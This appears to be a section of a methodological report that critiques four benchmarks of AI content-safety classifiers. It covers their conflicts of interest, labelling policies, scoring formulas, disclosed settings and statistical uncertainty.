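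GuardBench has the least apparent conflict of interest of the four comparisons, since its creators work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which doesn't sell guardrails. However, the best-known account of its results comes from IBM Research, whose company has models in the ranking. *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, published in 2025, reported that Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places. The leaderboard confirms this, but six of its 15 entries are IBM's, and a company that enters more versions can fill more places. IBM also describes GuardBench as a test of detecting hallucinated content, but the leaderboard has no column for that.

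White Circle has the most direct conflict of interest. It chose the harm categories, the scoring formula and the penalty for slow responses, then entered two of its own models. It says they outperform ShieldGemma, PromptGuard and OpenAI's tools "across all key metrics".

Companies often publish comparisons that include their own products. Fiddler AI's *2025 Benchmarks Report* (2025) compares the company's guard models with products from Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), published on Red Hat's developer website, compares Red Hat's guardrails with Jev decision models.

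A seller can get a favourable result without falsifying anything, by choosing harms that its product covers, running a rival on an unsuitable setting or making its best measure the headline. Readers can check these choices if the seller discloses them. Results that go against the publisher's interest deserve some extra trust. In Mistral's own test, for example, gpt-oss-safeguard beat Shieldstral at following unfamiliar policies. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a guide to its Nemotron models, sensibly acknowledges that NVIDIA measured most of the benchmark results it publishes for them, and asks people who cite a result to name who ran the test, the exact model, the testing software and the date.

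### Which harms and which safe items

Kumar publishes the number of items in each category, which many test builders don't do. The content-moderation set has 39 items for hate, 33 for self-harm, 33 for illegal activity, 31 for harassment, 25 for violence and one labelled "other". The remaining 238 are safe. It has no category named for sexual content, although OpenAI and Azure both claim to detect it.

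Kumar calls the datasets "category-balanced". The harmful categories are of similar size, but the safe items form a single group, so nobody could calculate a false-alarm rate for self-harm or hate, even with every verdict.

The safe items in the prompt-injection set are better designed, because they are legitimate technical questions close to the subject of security, such as how AI safety guardrails work. Pangea's published scores imply that it caught 198 of the 200 attacks and flagged 66 of the 200 safe questions. Kumar describes this as occasionally flagging legitimate questions, which understates a rate of one in three.

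Artificial Analysis chose datasets by the kind of prompt they contain rather than by harm category. It included both ToxicChat's ordinary messages and XSTest's safe prompts that look unsafe, which is a strength because a classifier can behave very differently on the two.

In NVIDIA's own tests, Nemotron 3.5 appears to have flagged a much larger share of safe prompts on XSTest than on sets of ordinary questions. Its accuracy and F1 on XSTest are both 0.85. If NVIDIA used all 450 prompts, the model must have flagged between about 18% and 28% of the safe ones. On three sets of ordinary questions about images and documents, which NVIDIA assumed to be entirely safe, the model flagged between 0.1% and 6%.

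GuardBench is the broadest of the four, with English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. Its leaderboard averages six F1 scores, one for prompts in each language and one for English replies. Two thirds of the total therefore comes from non-English prompts, and only a sixth comes from replies. This matters a lot for a model that works well only in English:

| Model | Average (rank) | English prompts | English replies | Non-English prompts (mean) |
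|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8B) | 86.4 (1) | 90.1 | 86.2 | 85.5 |
| Aegis Defensive | 82.2 (5) | 85.0 | 78.7 | 82.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 78.3 (9) | 82.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| MD-Judge | 74.3 (11) | 86.1 | 85.9 | 68.5 |

MD-Judge ranks eleventh overall on the leaderboard but second on English replies, and it would rank fifth if only the two English columns counted. A company with only English-speaking users could easily overlook it by looking only at the overall averages. The leaderboard doesn't break results down by harm category, and its section for more detailed results is still marked "Coming soon".

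CircleGuardBench has the most detailed list of harms and pairs harmful questions with jailbreak versions of them. It measures false alarms with safe, neutral queries rather than ones that closely resemble the harmful questions.

### Whose labels, under which policy

TrueFoundry's items carry a separate answer key for each provider, a method that can reward narrow coverage. The published precision, recall and accuracy make it possible to work out what happened:

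| Service | Harmful items flagged | Safe items flagged | F1 | 95% interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 142 of 162 | 12 of 238 | 0.899 | 88.9% to 94.3% |
| Azure | 117 of 162 | 30 of 238 | 0.757 | 77.1% to 84.7% |
| PromptFoo | 92 of 162 | 57 of 238 | 0.592 | 63.6% to 72.7% |

The figures for all three services are consistent with the same set of 162 harmful items. If Azure's key had not required it to detect illegal activity, its total of harmful items would probably have been lower, so the keys were either identical for this task or differed in ways that cancelled out. Buyers can therefore compare the scores more directly than the description of the method suggests.

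It also means that Azure probably lost points on illegal activity, which is mostly outside its policy but within OpenAI's. Suppose Azure caught none of the 33 items in that category and OpenAI caught all of them. Azure would then have caught 117 of the other 129 harmful items (91%), and OpenAI 109 (84%). These assumptions are extreme but consistent with the published totals, so the test doesn't show which service is better at detecting hate, self-harm, harassment and violence.

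Kumar reports that TrueFoundry curated all the items by hand, but does not say how many people labelled them or how often they agreed. There is also no written policy that a reader could check the labels against.

Artificial Analysis kept the original labels of its three datasets, so its headline score combines three ideas of what counts as harmful. It also had to write policies for the classifiers that take one, and these differ in content. The text for Granite Guardian lists "jailbreak attempts" among the things to flag, but the policy for gpt-oss-safeguard and the guideline for ShieldGemma don't. If Granite Guardian flags one of WildGuardTest's harmless requests disguised as a jailbreak, this counts as a false alarm even though the flag follows the instructions it was given.

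For ShieldGemma, Artificial Analysis put weapons, fraud, self-harm, hate and several other harms into one guideline called "No Dangerous Content", whereas Google has separate policies for hate and harassment. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that this makes the model's task broader than advertised. A low score would therefore be weak evidence of how ShieldGemma performs with Google's own definitions.

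For CircleGuardBench, White Circle had three language models (Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2) judge each response, and removed any they disagreed on. This excludes many of the difficult cases, and White Circle doesn't describe any human check for mistakes the three models share.

Its categories also amount to a strict policy. One covers prompts for stories or roleplay about crime, and another covers instructions for buying alcohol or tobacco. A novelist's request for help with a heist scene could therefore count as harmful here, while all three of the policies that Artificial Analysis wrote expressly allow fiction. A classifier built for a writing app could score poorly on this benchmark because it correctly allows such requests.

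White Circle publishes a table that matches categories to those of Llama Guard, OpenAI and Google. This is good practice, partly because it lets readers find errors. For example, the table lists a profanity category for OpenAI, but OpenAI's 13 categories don't include one. The table also omits some of the benchmark's categories, such as academic cheating and environmental harm, so readers can't tell from it whether a rival classifier missed that content because it failed to detect it or because its categories don't cover it.

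### Settings and training overlap

Artificial Analysis has the best disclosure of these comparisons. It prints the full text of every prompt and policy it supplied, and it groups the models by how much of that text came from their makers. Readers can see the jailbreak problem described above only because it published these details. It also ran the models at temperature 0, so that each gave its most likely answer every time, and used each model's own output format.

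Kumar gives much less detail. Kumar used OpenAI's "omni-moderation-latest" rather than the dated version, and doesn't give the severity level that counted as a flag for Azure. A higher level might have removed some of Azure's 30 false alarms but caused more misses. PromptFoo uses a language model to detect harm, but Kumar doesn't name the model or give its instructions.

The GuardBench leaderboard lists no thresholds or prompts, and its entry on reproducibility is also marked "Coming soon". A public Python library partly makes up for this by letting other people run the evaluation.

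TrueFoundry's staff assembled their own test items instead of taking them from public datasets, so the classifiers are unlikely to have seen them in training. This is an advantage over larger benchmarks. Artificial Analysis used well-known public sets. A third of WildGuard's headline score there comes from WildGuardTest, which is related to WildGuard's training data, and Artificial Analysis doesn't flag the overlap.

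Mozilla.ai's documentation for a library that gives access to many guardrails records such details in a useful way. Under the rules in *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, two scores are comparable only if they belong to the same cohort, which requires, among other things, the same dataset revision. The library's page on *Nemotron Content Safety* gives an F1 of 0.824 on OpenAI's moderation dataset and has columns for the threshold, the testing software, the source of the figure and possible contamination (overlap with training data), but it lists the dataset's revision as "unspecified".

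Response times have the same problem as accuracy. Kumar measured response times both from the customer's side and on the server alone, but reports a single latency column without specifying which measurement it shows. The column lists 52 milliseconds for Azure and 192 for OpenAI, but if these are customer-side times, some of the gap could come from the network. Artificial Analysis timed its self-hosted models on the machine that ran them and OpenAI's service over the internet. It discloses this, so readers can discount the comparison with OpenAI, but it still puts both kinds of figure in the same chart.

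### How the scores were combined

The headline score from Artificial Analysis is the mean of three F1 scores, and F1 depends on how many of the items are harmful. About 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are toxic, compared with 44% unsafe prompts in XSTest. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 on both sets:

| Change to the classifier | F1 on ToxicChat | F1 on XSTest |
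|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Recall rises to 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

Halving the false alarms adds 14 points on ToxicChat and only 3 on XSTest. XSTest is in the suite to expose classifiers that flag harmless prompts, but false alarms on it barely lower the average. Most of the penalty for false alarms comes from ToxicChat, where the safe messages are usually much easier to recognise. A developer who wanted to rank higher would therefore gain most by reducing false alarms on everyday chat.

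Artificial Analysis partly makes up for the limits of its single headline score by also plotting recall against specificity, both overall and for each dataset. Someone who wants to know how a classifier handles harmless prompts that sound alarming can look at its specificity on XSTest instead of the headline score. But the results are in charts rather than a table, so they are harder to recheck or reweight.

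White Circle's formula for CircleGuardBench multiplies several F1 scores, then reduces the result for errors during the test and slow responses. A perfectly accurate classifier that takes the maximum acceptable time scores 0.7. If the formula multiplied three F1 scores, a very fast classifier with 0.89 on each would score 0.705 and rank above the perfectly accurate one. Some deployers would agree with that ranking, but a child-safety team or a service that reviews posts overnight would not. Because the value of speed depends on the product, it should be reported in a separate column.

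Of the four, only Kumar reported confidence intervals. They are correctly calculated, but only for accuracy on the whole set. Kumar describes a margin of 3 to 5 points as tight enough to tell providers apart, which is true of the overall scores but not of a category with 25 items. Kumar also ranks the providers by F1 without giving intervals for it. These would be roughly 0.86 to 0.93 for OpenAI and 0.70 to 0.81 for Azure.

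Artificial Analysis reports no confidence intervals, although its samples are larger. If a classifier had an F1 of 0.85 on XSTest and WildGuardTest and 0.65 on ToxicChat, the 95% interval around its average would be about two points either way, so classifiers ranked next to each other and one point apart are effectively tied.

### Which conclusions hold up

On the items and settings used in TrueFoundry's test, OpenAI missed fewer harmful items than Azure and flagged fewer safe ones, so it ranks ahead however the two errors are weighted. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence would be weakest if the two services never made a mistake on the same item, and even then the p-value would be about 0.003 for misses and 0.008 for false alarms.

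Kumar goes further and credits OpenAI with a strong balance of precision and recall "across Hate, Violence, SelfHarm, and Harassment categories", but the post contains no results for individual categories. The published precision would also drop on live traffic. If 5% of that traffic were harmful, the same error rates would cut precision from 0.92 to 0.48 for OpenAI and from 0.80 to 0.23 for Azure.

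In the personal-data test, Azure reacted to 186 of the 215 texts with personal data and to none of the 185 without. Kumar writes that every item Azure flagged was genuine, but the test can't show this because it recorded only whether Azure reacted to each text, not whether it marked the right words.

The Artificial Analysis comparison is good evidence of how the tested versions handle three kinds of English prompts when run with prompts that anyone can inspect. Its main conclusion, that the best guardrail depends on which error is worse for the product, fits evidence from other tests. Its ranking of models by average F1 is much less useful, especially for the classifiers that relied on a policy written by Artificial Analysis.

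A Granite Guardian model has the highest score in all six GuardBench columns, so IBM's claim to lead the benchmark holds however the columns are weighted. On English replies, though, its lead over MD-Judge is only about a third of a point. The larger problem is that the leaderboard is out of date. Its newest entries are from the Granite Guardian 3.2 series, and it omits Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard, Nemotron 3.5, IBM's own Granite Guardian 4.1 and all hosted moderation APIs. It is a fair record of which open models led in early 2025, but it would be a poor basis for a purchase in late 2026.

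White Circle's claim that its models lead is the hardest to accept, because the company controlled every choice that could affect the ranking and labeled the items under a stricter policy than many deployers would want. An evaluator who relabels the items under another policy could still use its list of harms and its method of rewriting harmful questions as jailbreaks. Comparing the models would require a test that White Circle didn't design.

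The table lists what each comparison did about the main requirements:

| Requirement | TrueFoundry | Artificial Analysis | GuardBench | CircleGuardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake in the result | No, sells access to the services | Partly, NVIDIA was a partner | Yes | No, sells competing models |
| One task per score | Yes | Yes, prompts only | No, averages prompts and replies | No, multiplies several scores |
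| Harm categories with item counts | Yes, but no sexual content | No | No | Categories, but no counts |
| Safe items close to harmful ones | For prompt injection | Yes, in XSTest | Not specified | No, neutral queries |
| Labels under one stated policy | No written policy | No, three datasets' labels | No, many datasets' labels | Categories defined, labels from language models |
| Settings disclosed | Few | Yes, with every prompt | Not on the leaderboard | Partly, a sample prompt |
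| Protection from training overlap | Yes, items assembled in-house | No | Partly, five new datasets | Partly, newly written jailbreaks |
| Both error rates available | Yes, from precision and recall | Yes, in charts | No, F1 only | Not in the announcement |
| Results for each harm category | No | No | No | Not in the announcement |
| Uncertainty | Intervals for accuracy | None | None | None in the announcement |
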